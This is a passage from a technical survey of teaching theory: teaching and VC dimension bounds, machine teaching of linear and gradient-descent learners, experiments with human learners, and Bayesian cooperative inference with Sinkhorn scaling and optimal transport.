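| Teaching dimension | The class | 100 | No finite lesson | 10 |
| Recursive | The class, and the expectation that both follow the procedure | 1 | No finite lesson | 10 |
| Preference-based | The class and an order of preference | 1 | 1 | 10 |
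| No-clash | The class and the meaning of each lesson | 1 | 1 | 5 |

### Recursive teaching and VC dimension

The teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension, which measures how many random examples a learner needs. Teaching and VC dimension are more closely related when the learner expects a helpful teacher. To bound the recursive teaching dimension, it is enough to prove that every class of VC dimension d contains at least one concept with a short lesson. The procedure can remove that concept, and the same result applies to what is left because removing concepts from a class can't raise its VC dimension.

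A simple argument shows that some concept always has a lesson of at most log₂|C| examples. If we repeatedly pick a point on which the remaining concepts disagree and keep only those that give the less common label, each step removes at least half of them. For a class of 1,024 concepts this gives at most ten examples, but the bound grows with the size of the class even if the VC dimension, d, is low. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* reduced the dependence on class size to log log|C|, but introduced a factor exponential in d. Chen, Cheng and Tang then removed the dependence on class size, though their bound was still exponential in d. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) lowered the bound to the order of d².

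The recursive teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension. The standard example is Manfred Warmuth's class of ten concepts on five points arranged in a ring. Five concepts contain two neighboring points, and the other five contain two neighbors plus the point opposite them. The VC dimension is 2. Any two labeled examples of a concept also fit at least one other concept, so even the easiest concept needs three examples and the recursive teaching dimension is 3. No-clash teaching needs only two examples. For a three-point concept, the teacher shows the two neighbors, both labeled "yes". For a two-point concept, the teacher shows the first of the two neighbors, going clockwise, labeled "yes" and the opposite point labeled "no".

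In 2015 Simon and Zilles asked whether the recursive teaching dimension is at most a constant times d, and the question was still open in late 2026. Several families of classes satisfy such a bound. Doliwa, Simon and Zilles found that for many of them, including all classes of VC dimension 1, the recursive teaching dimension is no higher than the VC dimension. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs*, a 2025 paper, adds a linear bound for a family of classes built on graphs.

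The greedy method behind the quadratic bound may not be able to settle the question. At each step, it adds to the lesson the k labeled points that leave the fewest concepts. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) proves limits on this method for every k up to a small fraction of d, so a proof of the linear bound may have to consider how larger groups of points interact.

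In *sample compression*, a related problem, one keeps a few examples from a labeled sample so that someone who sees only those can recover all the other labels. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that on the order of d² log² d examples are always enough, together with a little side information. The best earlier bound that depended only on d was exponential. Google's AI system found the result autonomously. The result doesn't improve the bound for recursive teaching, which Cai and colleagues still give as order d². The problems differ because a teacher can choose from all the points and adapt the order of concepts to the class, while a compression scheme can use only points in the sample.

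For no-clash teaching, a stronger conjecture is that the dimension never exceeds d. Fallat and colleagues knew of no class that violates it. Liu and Li offered a proof for all finite classes, but it fails on Warmuth's class. When d = 2, the proof assumes that some pair of labeled points always fits exactly one of the remaining concepts, but every labeled pair in Warmuth's class fits two or three. Because the proof removes concepts in rounds, it would also show, if valid, that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension.

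The conjecture therefore remains open in general, but *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* proves it for one more family. A planar graph is a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each concept in the family consists of one node and its neighbors. Two examples are always enough, whereas the earlier bound was five. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-hard if the class contains only some of the neighborhoods.

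When the teacher presents examples in sequence, some models already need at most a constant times d examples. In these models the learner's preferences can depend on its current guess, so the teacher can lead it through intermediate concepts to the target. According to Fallat and colleagues, no other kind of teaching was known in 2022 to achieve this bound.

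## Machine teaching: optimizing lessons against a learning algorithm

The learners in the last two sections start with a set of concepts and discard those that contradict the examples. Most learning programs instead use a fixed procedure, such as averaging or minimizing an error, to turn data into a single answer. In Zhu's version of machine teaching, the teacher takes that procedure as given and searches for data that will make it produce the target.

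### The two-level problem

Let A be the learning algorithm, D the lesson and t the target. After the lesson, the learner is in the state A(D). The teacher's problem is then:

minimize over D: distance(A(D), t) + cost(D)

The problem has two levels because A is usually an optimization itself. A common kind of learner picks the parameters w that minimize

(errors of w on the examples in D) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

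where λ sets how strongly the learner prefers small parameters. To judge one candidate lesson, the teacher must work out what this inner optimization would return, and then compare the result with what other lessons would achieve.

Zhu and colleagues also describe two variants. The teacher can minimize the teaching cost of getting the learner within a given distance of the target, or minimize that distance without exceeding a fixed cost. The teaching dimension is a case of the first variant, with the number of examples as the cost and no error allowed. Data poisoning has the same form as teaching, except that the target is harmful and the cost measures how much the attacker changes the existing training data.

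Teaching effort can depend on more than the number of examples. In a version of the cut-off task, Zhu considers a learner with poor eyesight. Two examples on opposite sides of the boundary, a distance ε apart, take this learner c/ε effort to absorb. The loss falls as log ε when the examples move closer together, so the teacher minimizes log ε + c/ε, and the best gap is c. If c is a hundredth of the line, the teacher in the 1,000-point example should use points about ten apart, rather than 700 and 701.

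Even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard, since they include the set cover problem. The teacher can take a shortcut when the learner's answer depends on the data only through a summary, such as the sum of the examples. The teacher first finds the best value of the summary, which is often easy, and then looks for examples that produce it. For instance, if the summary is the sum and the sum of squares, and the best values for three examples are 3 and 5, the teacher can use 0, 1 and 2.

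### Compensating for what the learner already believes

Suppose a learner is estimating how late a bus runs on average. It starts with a guess m and gives that guess as much weight as r observations. After one example x, a Bayesian learner of the standard kind has the estimate

(r·m + x) / (r + 1)

Setting this equal to the target t and solving for x gives

x = t + r(t − m)

If the learner believes the bus is on time (m = 0) with the weight of four observations (r = 4), and the true average delay is 1 minute, the best single example is a day when the bus was 5 minutes late. The learner averages four imaginary zeros and one 5 to get 1. A typical day with a delay of 1 minute would move the estimate only to 0.2.

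Zhu calls this overshooting. The average of n examples should be t + r(t − m)/n, so the examples in a longer lesson can be less extreme. Two examples should average 3 minutes, four should average 2, and forty 1.1. A teacher who shows only typical days needs 76 of them to bring the estimate up to 0.95 minutes.

By the same logic, the best lesson can omit an outcome that really occurs. In another of Zhu's examples, three outcomes have probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent, and the learner begins as if it had seen them 6, 3 and 1 times. If examples are free, the teacher outweighs this initial belief with thousands of examples in nearly the true proportions. If each example costs 0.3, the best lesson has ten examples, two of the second outcome and eight of the third. It omits the first outcome because the learner already expects it too often. On Zhu's combined measure of loss and cost, where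 lower is better, this lesson scores 2.65, while a ten-example lesson in the true proportions of 1, 3 and 6 scores 4.51.

Sometimes a teacher does best by giving no examples. Suppose a learner considers two bell curves equally likely, one centered slightly to the left of zero and the other slightly to the right, and the left one is correct. The teacher may use only examples between −1 and 1. If each example carries a penalty of 0.1, the best lesson is two examples at −1, which raise the learner's belief in the correct curve from 50 to 88 percent. If the penalty is 0.5, even one example doesn't improve the learner's belief enough to justify it.

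Zhu draws a similar conclusion for learners who are estimating an average, but there a strong prior belief is a reason not to teach only if the teacher can't use examples that overshoot the target. The formula for the best number of examples is 1/(2c) − r, where c is the penalty for each example, and Zhu infers from it that a teacher should leave a learner alone if its prior belief is too strong. The formula assumes that the examples always add up to whatever puts the learner on target, which is impossible if there are none. In the bus example, if delays vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the formula implies that the teacher should give no examples once c exceeds 0.125. But the single example of 5 minutes lowers the loss by 2.1, so it is worth giving whenever c is below 2.1.

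Overshooting can involve lying to the learner. A delay of 5 minutes may be a real, though unusual, observation, but in other problems the teacher has to attach a false label. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every item correctly, from a lying teacher, who may give any item any label, and they note that lying may raise ethical questions in education.

### Teaching sets for linear learners

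Many standard learning programs are *linear*, meaning they multiply each feature of an item by a weight and add up the results. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) worked out the smallest teaching sets for three of them. *Ridge regression* predicts a number and penalizes large weights. *Support vector machines* (SVMs) and *logistic regression* sort items into two classes.

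A teacher who knows the learner's algorithm can easily teach some things that are impossible to teach in the classic theory, such as an exact cut-off on a continuous line. An SVM places its boundary midway between the closest "no" and "yes" examples, so the teacher needs only one of each, on opposite sides of the cut-off and equally far from it. The examples don't have to be close to the cut-off.

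The number of examples depends on what the teacher wants. If it's enough for the learner to put the boundary in the right place, SVMs and logistic regression need two examples, or one if the boundary has to pass through zero. If the learner must also reach the exact target weights, the numbers can be much higher. Here are the results for a learner with one weight, no constant term, λ = 1 and a target weight of 3:

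| Learner | Examples needed in general | For this target | A smallest lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | The item 1 with the value 6 |
| SVM | λ‖w‖², rounded up | 9 | Nine copies of the item 1/3, labeled "yes" |
| Logistic regression | λ‖w‖²/0.2785, rounded up | 33 | 33 copies of an item near 0.35, labeled "yes" |

The preference for small weights pulls the learner toward zero, with strength 3 at a weight of 3, and the examples have to balance this pull. In ridge regression, an example pulls harder the further its value is from the learner's prediction, so one example with an exaggerated value is enough. With a weight of 3, the correct value for the item 1 would be 3, but the teacher gives 6 and the learner shrinks its estimate to 3. This is the same calculation as in the bus example, with a prior guess of 0 and λ as the weight on that guess.

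An SVM's examples can't be exaggerated in this way. The SVM stops responding to a "yes" example once the weight times the item exceeds 1. At a weight of 3, only items up to 1/3 have an effect. An item's pull equals its size, so each example contributes at most 1/3 and the teacher needs nine examples. In logistic regression, an example's pull weakens gradually as the learner becomes more confident, which makes the maximum per example even smaller.

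So the same target takes 1, 9 or 33 examples depending on the algorithm, whereas the classic teaching dimension assigns each concept in a class one number. These lessons would also look strange to a person. Liu and Zhu mention that a teacher could require varied examples, but don't study that case.

### Teaching one step at a time

Much of modern machine learning doesn't process its data as a batch. In *stochastic gradient descent*, the learner sees one example at a time and after each one shifts its weights slightly in the direction that reduces its error on that example. For a learner with a single weight w that minimizes squared error, the update after an item x with value y is

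new w = w − s(wx − y)x

where s is the step size. If the teacher labels items correctly, then y = tx, and subtracting t from both sides gives

new w − t = (1 − s·x²)(w − t)

Each example multiplies the learner's error by 1 − s·x². The teacher can make this factor zero by choosing x² = 1/s, so the learner reaches the target in one step.

With a step size of 0.01, the right item is 10. An item of 1 reduces the error by only 1 percent, so it takes 459 of them to bring the error down to a hundredth of its original size. Items larger than 10 make the learner overshoot. An item of 12 leaves it on the other side of the target with 44 percent of its original error, and an item of 15 leaves it further away than it started.

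Unlike the teacher in the bus example, this teacher doesn't need to know where the learner starts, because the same item works from every starting point. It also doesn't have to exaggerate the label. But it must know the learner's step size, just as the teacher in the bus example must know the strength of the learner's prior belief. A later section covers what happens when these assumptions are wrong.

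If there are many weights, one example usually can't finish the job, because it moves the weights only along the direction of x. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, propose a teacher that looks one step ahead and picks the example that will bring the learner closest to the target. The squared distance after the next step is

(squared distance now) + s²·(difficulty) − 2s·(usefulness)

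*Difficulty* is the squared size of the gradient, which is the correction from the example before the step size scales it down. *Usefulness* measures how well that correction lines up with the error the teacher wants to remove, which is the direction from the target to the learner's current weights. With one weight, the best balance between the two is again x² = 1/s.

This trade-off tends to produce a curriculum. Early in the lesson, difficult examples would cause large corrections that move the learner away from the target, so the teacher picks easy ones. Near the target, corrections are small and usefulness matters more. When Liu and colleagues taught a program to distinguish handwritten digits, their teacher started with clear digits and moved on to ambiguous ones. Khan and colleagues had explained the same order by supposing that early examples must help the learner discover which feature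 matters.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the teacher can construct any item up to a certain size, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the target grows only as log(1/ε) for many standard learners. If the teacher must choose from a fixed pool, how quickly the learner approaches the target depends on whether the pool contains items that point in enough different directions. They also give a condition under which their teacher never does worse than random examples. Squared error meets this condition if the teacher may use all items up to a given size.

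In Liu and colleagues' experiments, learners converged faster with the teacher than with random examples, on artificial data, on digits and on the last layer of an image-recognition network. On the artificial data, the teacher's sequence also beat random draws from the same selected examples, so part of the benefit came from the order. The learners were all programs. Liu and colleagues also compared the teacher's choices with video recorded from an infant's viewpoint during play and found that both contained long stretches of the same object, but this comparison did not test teaching.

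The teacher in this scheme knows the learner's current weights, its step size and its update rule. *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers* (2020) suggests estimating a student's starting weights from the student's answers to an initial set of questions. The teacher still assumes that the student learns by gradient descent.

### Why the best next example can be the wrong one

Looking one step ahead is a greedy method, and it can fail here as it can in the set cover problem. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) instead optimize the whole sequence of examples at once to find the shortest one. They use control theory, treating the learner's weights as the state, the examples as the controls and the update rule f as the law of motion.

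Let V(w) be the smallest number of examples that can bring the learner from w to the target. Then V is 0 at the target, and everywhere else

V(w) = 1 + min over (x, y) of V(f(w, x, y))

An ideal teacher would choose the example that leads to the lowest V. The greedy teacher in effect uses distance to the target in place of V, which works only if a learner closer to the target needs fewer examples.

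For a gradient-descent learner with two weights, a greedy teacher, which picks each example to bring the weights as close as possible to the target, often doesn't find the shortest teaching sequence. Lessard and colleagues limit both the length of the input x and the size of the label y to 1 and set the step size to 0.01. To move the learner from weights (0, 1) to (1, 0), the greedy teacher needs 219 examples, while the best sequence they found has 151.

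This happens because the learner can reduce its weights much faster than it can increase them. If its prediction for an item is p and the teacher gives the label 1, the squared length of the weight vector changes by about 2s(1 − p)p. This is largest when p is 1/2, so the squared length can grow by only about s/2, or 0.005, per example. The greedy teacher quickly removes the unwanted second weight and gets near the target by ordinary distance, but it also shortens the weight vector and must then lengthen it again in tiny steps. Increasing the length from 0.5 to 1 takes about 150 examples. The best sequence takes a less direct path that avoids much of this slow lengthening.

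The difference is much larger when the weights are large. In the most extreme comparison, the greedy teacher needs 10,581 examples, a method that moves the learner in a straight line toward the target needs 2,849, and the optimal sequence needs 346. The paper lists this task as going from (0, 8) to (16, 0), but the start and target appear to be swapped, because at 0.005 per example that much growth would take about 38,000 steps.

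Finding V for every possible state usually takes too much computation, so Lessard and colleagues calculate a single path from the start to the target. They prove that, in the limit of very small steps, an optimal path for this type of learner always lies in a plane, however many weights there are. This makes the search much easier. But the resulting plan is open-loop, meaning that all the examples are fixed in advance, so small numerical errors accumulate and the learner gradually drifts off the path. Lessard and colleagues suggest adjusting the examples along the way to steer the learner back, as some controllers for autonomous race cars do.

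### Do optimized lessons work on people?

The teacher can look up a program's learning algorithm but has to rely on a psychological model of a person, so an experiment with people tests the model and the optimization together. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) ran such an experiment in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, computing lessons from two versions of a model and checking which lessons helped people more.

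The task was to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Longer lines were more likely to belong to one category, but the categories overlapped, so that even the best possible strategy would be wrong 21.6 percent of the time. In the model, people remember every training example and compare a new line with all of them. The total similarity to each category is

S = b + sum of e^(−c·distance) over the category's examples

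and the chance of choosing the first category is

S₁^γ / (S₁^γ + S₂^γ)

The exponent γ represents memory capacity. If γ is high, the learner reliably picks the category with the greater similarity, even when the difference is slight. If γ is low, the learner seems to consult only a few memories and often picks the wrong category. Patil and colleagues took b, c and a γ of about 4.8 from an earlier experiment on people, and created a high-capacity learner by multiplying γ by ten.

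On a scale of lengths from 0 to 1, the boundary is at 0.5. Suppose the lesson has ten lines of length 0.435 and ten of length 0.565, which is close to the ideal lesson for a cut-off in the classic theory. At test, the low-capacity learner puts even the longest line in the right category only 64 percent of the time, because the two groups of memories are similar. The high-capacity learner gets it right more than 99 percent of the time. If the two groups were at 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the low-capacity learner would get it right 94 percent of the time.

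For the low-capacity learner, the computer therefore recommended two tight clumps far from the boundary. The high-capacity learner has many equally good lessons, of which Patil and colleagues used two, one with clumps near the boundary and one with lines spread evenly over the whole range. A fourth lesson consisted of random lines with realistic, sometimes misleading labels. The model predicted these error rates:

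| Lesson of 20 lines | Low-capacity model | High-capacity model |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Evenly spread | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% on average | 26.2% on average |

Patil and colleagues recruited 600 people online and randomly assigned each to one of the four lessons. After 20 training lines with feedback, everyone classified the same 60 lines without feedback. People trained on the far clumps or the spread lines agreed with the best possible strategy more often than the other two groups. The paper gives test statistics but no effect sizes. With about 150 people per group, the statistics correspond to modest advantages over random lines, roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the far clumps and 0.4 for the spread lines. The advantages over the near clumps were about 0.4 and 0.5, respectively.

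People did worse with the near clumps than with random lines, by about 0.3 standard deviations on a measure of expected error. This is the most informative result. The low-capacity model predicts it, while the high-capacity model predicts the opposite. Label quality is also hard to credit as the explanation, since the near clumps had perfectly consistent labels and the random lines did not. Patil and colleagues found that 97 percent of people could see the difference between the two lengths in the near clumps when both lines were shown side by side. But in training the lines appeared one at a time at random positions on the screen, so some people may still have confused them.

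The experiment gives good evidence that people benefit from examples away from the boundary, but no evidence that calculating the exact lesson adds anything. The far clumps, which were the computed optimum for human-like learners, did not do significantly better than the spread lines, which imitated a lesson that psychologists had earlier designed by intuition. The model had predicted a difference of only 1.6 percentage points between the two, which the experiment was probably too small to detect.

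Sen, Patel and colleagues (2018) made a more demanding comparison in *For Teaching Perceptual Fluency, Machines Beat Human Experts*. Chemistry students have to recognize at a glance which molecule a diagram shows and match it to a different kind of diagram of the same molecule. They learn this mostly through practice, and the usual advice is to vary the diagrams so that consecutive ones differ in irrelevant features. An enormous number of sequences fit that advice. Sen and colleagues built a computer model of how undergraduates learn the task, had an algorithm search for the practice sequence that taught the model best, and gave that sequence to people online.

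People learned more from this sequence than from a random one or from one designed by an expert in both chemistry and perceptual learning. The line-length experiment had no comparison with an expert, which matters because a lesson can beat random examples and still be worse than what a competent teacher would choose. But beating one expert's sequence doesn't mean the method would beat good teachers in general. The task also suits the method unusually well, because people learn the skill through many short practice problems and a teacher can't convey it by explanation.

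The same approach has produced gains on a larger task, but only with simulated learners. *Enhancing generalization through an optimized sequential curriculum* optimized a sequence of 10,000 words for neural networks that learn to convert spelling into sound. The networks' average accuracy on words outside the training sequence rose from 51 to 59 percent. These networks are established models of how people learn to read, but whether the sequence would help a child depends on how closely children's learning resembles theirs.

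More recent experiments on people have altered the examples as well as selecting them. Researchers have used neural networks that imitate human vision to enhance the features that distinguish one category of image from another. They reported that people then learned to classify images better, including microscope images of tissue and close-up photographs of skin. The network models the learner's vision more than the full learning process, so this approach relies on a less ambitious assumption than the chemistry sequence did.

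## Bayesian pedagogy: teacher and learner reasoning about each other

The learners in the previous section didn't account for how their examples were chosen. A ridge regression program processes an exaggerated example the same way whether a teacher designed it or it came up by chance. People in a lesson usually know that someone chose the examples for them, and this knowledge can help them learn more from the examples. *Bayesian pedagogy* models this with probabilities. The teacher picks data to raise the learner's belief in the target, and the learner interprets the data assuming the teacher picked it for that purpose.

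Recursive and preference-based teaching rely on a similar expectation, but their learners settle on one concept and reject the rest. A Bayesian learner can be more or less sure of a concept, so Bayesian pedagogy also covers examples that make the target likely without proving it.

### Two equations that depend on each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the teacher and the learner with one equation each. For a hypothesis h and data d:

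P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". In the first equation, the teacher chooses among the data that are true of h and favors those that would make the learner believe h. The second is Bayes' rule, where P(h) is the learner's belief in h before the lesson. Here the rule uses the chance that a helpful teacher would choose d, rather than the usual chance of coming across d at random.

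The power α controls how strongly the teacher favors the best data. At 0, the teacher picks at random from everything true of h. At 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose a demonstration that would leave the learner twice as confident in h. As α grows, the teacher comes to use only the best data. That would be ideal for a teacher who knew exactly how the learner thinks, but Shafto and colleagues argue that a weaker preference is safer when the teacher may be wrong about the learner. They set α to 1 throughout their paper.

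Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a *literal learner*, who treats the data as if nobody had chosen it for teaching. From that learner's beliefs we can work out what a helpful teacher would show, and then what a *pedagogical learner*, who knows how that teacher chooses, would conclude. We then work out what a teacher of the pedagogical learner would show, and so on. When another round changes nothing, the process has reached a *fixed point*, and both equations hold.

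### One function or two

Suppose a toy has either one function or two, and the learner considers these possibilities equally likely. The teacher can demonstrate only one function if the toy has one, but can demonstrate either one or both if it has two. If the teacher chooses between those two demonstrations at random, they are equally likely.

A literal learner who sees "one" reasons that a one-function toy always produces this demonstration and a two-function toy produces it half the time. The probability that the toy has one function is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

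Now take a teacher with a two-function toy. Showing "one" would leave the literal learner with a belief of 1/3 in the truth, while showing "both" would leave the learner certain of it. With α = 1, the teacher chooses in the proportion 1/3 to 1, which means "one" a quarter of the time and "both" three quarters of the time. A learner who knows this and sees "one" gives the one-function toy a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5. Further rounds repeat the same two steps:

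| Rounds of mutual reasoning | Chance that the teacher of a two-function toy shows "one" | Learner's belief in one function after seeing "one" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

After k rounds, the learner's remaining doubt is 1/(2k + 3). At the fixed point, the teacher always shows "both" if there are two functions, and a learner who sees "one" is certain there is only one. Convergence is slow, and the learner's belief takes 49 rounds to pass 99 percent.

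The power α changes both how fast the learner's belief that the toy has one function rises and where it settles. With α = 2, the belief is 10/11 after one round and 122/123 after two. With α = 1/2, it never rises above 3/4, because the teacher of a two-function toy keeps showing "one" a third of the time. With α = 0, it stays at 2/3.

Some problems have several fixed points, and the starting assumption about unselected data determines which one the reasoning reaches. In the earlier example of two unrelated labels, both conventions for conveying two labels with one example are fixed points. But a learner who starts by assuming that examples are chosen at random reaches neither, and remains split evenly between the two concepts that fit, because no lesson starts out better than another. So this kind of reasoning can strengthen an existing difference between lessons, but it can't create the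 arbitrary codes that worried the theorists of collusion.

### What people taught and what they inferred

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with three games in which people acted as teachers or learners without meeting a partner.

In the rectangle game, the teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points, which the computer labels as inside or outside. The learner sees the labeled points and draws the rectangle. A smaller version shows why the model predicts that teachers will mark corners. Suppose the target is an entire line of three cells, and the teacher labels two of them. Only the whole line contains both end cells, while two neighboring cells also fit a shorter segment. A literal learner would be certain of the target after seeing the ends, but would give it a probability of only one half after seeing neighbors. After one round of reasoning about this learner, the teacher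 shows the ends half the time, up from a third when choosing at random.

Eighteen students at the University of Louisville each used two points to teach each of 30 rectangles. They could place both points inside, both outside or one of each. Adjusted for the area available, 87 percent of the inside points were in the corners of the rectangle, compared with 50 percent expected from random clicking, and 97 percent of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge, compared with 33 percent.

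The same 18 people and 26 others who had not taught then played the learner. All 44 were told that a teacher had chosen their points, but a computer had generated them. With two inside points, both groups drew rectangles with the points in their corners. With outside points, both drew the edge close to them. With one point of each kind, the model again predicts that the inside point will be in a corner. The people who had taught showed this pattern weakly, and the others showed the opposite.

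The 29 people in the control group showed neither the corner pattern nor a significant tendency to draw the edge close to outside points. However, they picked their own two points and then learned the labels, so the comparison with the other groups can't separate the effect of believing in a teacher from the effect of seeing different points.

The second game makes that separation. In it, 28 Berkeley students each chose three lines to teach a category of 27 lines, most of them of medium length. Random selection would usually produce three medium lines. The model predicts one short, one medium and one long line, which together show the center of the category and its extent. Nearly half the students chose that combination, and the model fitted the students' choices far better than random selection did.

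Another 84 people then saw three lines and rated whether new lines belonged to the category. Some saw lines a teacher had chosen, and others saw random lines. Within each group, some were told that the lines came from a teacher and others that they were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines generalized less broadly, whichever kind they saw. This is the best evidence in the paper that learners take the purpose of the examples into account, because the data were the same and only what people were told about them differed.

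In the third game, one event caused the other two, two events caused the third, or the three formed a causal chain. Teachers picked two of the events to switch on. Across the six possible pairs, the model's predictions correlated with teachers' choices at 0.94 to 0.97, depending on the causal structure.

Learners' judgments were most revealing when the data alone didn't settle the structure. Suppose the teacher switches on the same event twice and all three events come on each time. Both a chain and a common cause fit. But someone teaching a chain would have used the second turn to switch on the middle event, so the learner should favor the common cause. Results from people who had taught first confirmed all four predictions of this kind, while results from people who had only learned confirmed two. Shafto and colleagues also report one significant difference in the predicted direction among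 control participants who had been told that the choices came from someone trying to find out the structure, although they write that the control groups showed none of the predicted effects.

Together, the games show that people select examples with a purpose and that learners can use this. They are weaker evidence for this model, because the models it was compared with assumed random selection. A teacher who reasoned for only one round would also favor corners, so the model's fit doesn't show that people reach the fixed point.

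The predictions also depend on what the modeler assumes about perception. In an experiment that Avrahami and colleagues published in 1997, people teaching categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart favored examples away from the boundary, whereas the rectangle model predicts that teachers will choose negative examples close to the boundary. Shafto and colleagues reproduced the general pattern by adding perceptual noise, which makes examples near the boundary confusing. This is sensible and agrees with the line-length experiment in the previous section, but the equations don't predict much until someone specifies how the learner sees the examples.

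The model fits richer tasks even less well. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching regular expressions, which are patterns computers use to search text, by giving strings that match or don't match. The teachers gave their examples in clusters, which can make learning much easier, and the order carried information. A model that treats a lesson as an unordered set loses that information.

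### Scaling a matrix

*Cooperative inference* is the general version of this theory. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, show that when all hypotheses and all data start out equally likely, and the power is 1, mutual reasoning is just the repeated scaling of a table of numbers. Each row is a possible demonstration and each column a hypothesis. The toy example starts with the chances of each demonstration when nobody selects:

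| | One function | Two functions |
|---|---|---|
| "One" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Both" | 0 | 1/2 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the learner's beliefs, (2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1). Dividing each column of the result by its total gives the teacher's choices, and the teacher now says "one" for the two-function toy with probability 1/4. Scaling the rows again raises the learner's 2/3 to 4/5, and alternating between rows and columns reproduces the whole series. This procedure is called *Sinkhorn scaling*, and mathematicians had studied it for decades before anyone applied it to teaching.

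Yang and colleagues measure success by the average chance that the learner infers the right hypothesis from the teacher's choice. In the toy example, that chance is 2/3 with unselected data and a literal learner, 4/5 after the teacher and learner each do one round of reasoning, and 1 at the fixed point. It is 5/6 with a fixed-point teacher and a literal learner, so part of the gain comes from the teacher choosing better examples and the rest from the learner interpreting them better.

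Success can be perfect in a square table only if there is exactly one way to give each hypothesis a different demonstration that is true of it. The toy example meets this condition because the one-function toy must be given "one", which leaves "both" for the other toy. The cut-off code meets it for the same reason. With two unrelated labels there are two ways, and success stays at 1/2. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) prove in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* that if there are n ways, success is at least 1/n.

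They also prove that the scaling always converges, whatever the numbers of hypotheses and demonstrations, provided that every hypothesis has at least one possible demonstration and every demonstration is possible under at least one hypothesis. Earlier results covered only square tables. The speed of convergence depends on which entries are zero. If every nonzero entry belongs to some complete assignment of demonstrations to hypotheses, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor in each round. The toy example converges slowly because one nonzero entry, the chance of showing "one" for a two-function toy, belongs to no such assignment. The scaling reduces that entry toward zero more and more slowly.

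### Teaching as transport

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) connects this procedure to *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving material, originally piles of earth, from one arrangement to another with the least effort. In teaching, the material is probability, and the teacher has to distribute each hypothesis's probability over the available data.

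Sending hypothesis h to data d costs −log P_learner(h | d), plus any expense of presenting d. The cost is zero if d would make the learner certain of h, and it rises as the learner becomes less likely to infer h. The teacher looks for the plan P that solves

minimize over P: total cost(P) − (1/λ) × entropy(P)

where entropy measures how spread out the plan is. The plan must also use each hypothesis and each piece of data with a fixed overall frequency. Sinkhorn scaling finds the best plan, and with λ = 1 the result is the same as in cooperative inference.

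This view explains why the toy learner ends up certain. Each toy has probability one half, and each demonstration must too. The one-function toy can only be paired with "one", which uses up that demonstration's half, so the two-function toy must always be paired with "both". The certainty therefore depends on assuming that both demonstrations are equally common overall, as well as on the goodwill of the teacher and learner.

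The parameter λ plays a similar role to α, but here the power is applied once, before the scaling, while Shafto and colleagues apply it in every round. The two versions agree when the power is 1 but can differ otherwise. In the toy example, a power of 1/2 leaves Shafto and colleagues' learner at a probability of 3/4, while a learner who follows the transport plan still becomes certain.

Wang and colleagues use the framework to place other theories on one scale. They classify Zhu's machine teaching as a single step of reasoning in which the teacher always takes the best option. If the teacher picks the best data for each hypothesis separately, several hypotheses may end up with the same data. The full scaling avoids this where possible because it considers all the hypotheses together.

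### When teacher and learner disagree slightly

A teacher and a learner never share exactly the same table. Wang and colleagues prove that the final plan changes continuously with the table and with both sets of starting probabilities, so the difference between the teacher's and learner's plans shrinks toward zero as their disagreement does. Some disagreements have no effect on the result. For example, if the learner thinks that an unselected two-function toy would show "one" 90 percent of the time, and the teacher thinks 50 percent, both still reach the same fixed point.

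But continuity is a weak guarantee, because it doesn't say how small the disagreement has to be. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto note that, in general, no fixed multiple of the disagreement bounds its effect. The toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the learner thinks there is a small chance, ε, that a one-function toy will seem to show two functions, while the teacher considers this impossible. After unlimited reasoning, a learner who sees "one" believes in one function with a probability of about

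1 / (1 + √ε)

If ε is 1 percent, the belief is 91 percent instead of 100. To cut the loss to 1 percentage point, ε has to fall to 0.01 percent.

The damage can be much greater with more hypotheses. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the teacher's table for three demonstrations and three hypotheses is:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The teacher's table allows only one assignment: A for X, B for Y and C for Z. The learner's table is the same except that it has 0.1 instead of 0 for C and X. This allows a second assignment, A for Y, B for Z and C for X. Its entries multiply to 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, compared with 1 for the teacher's assignment, so the learner favors the wrong one. With λ = 1, the learner infers the right hypothesis only 41 percent of the time.

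Raising λ makes this worse because it exaggerates the differences in the tables. Success falls to 32 percent at λ = 2 and 25 percent at λ = 3, and approaches zero as λ grows. (The paper gives 25 percent for λ = 2, but that is the value for λ = 3.) This supports the earlier argument for a soft preference. A high λ can make teaching more reliable when both parties share the same table, but it can make them misunderstand each other completely if they favor different assignments.

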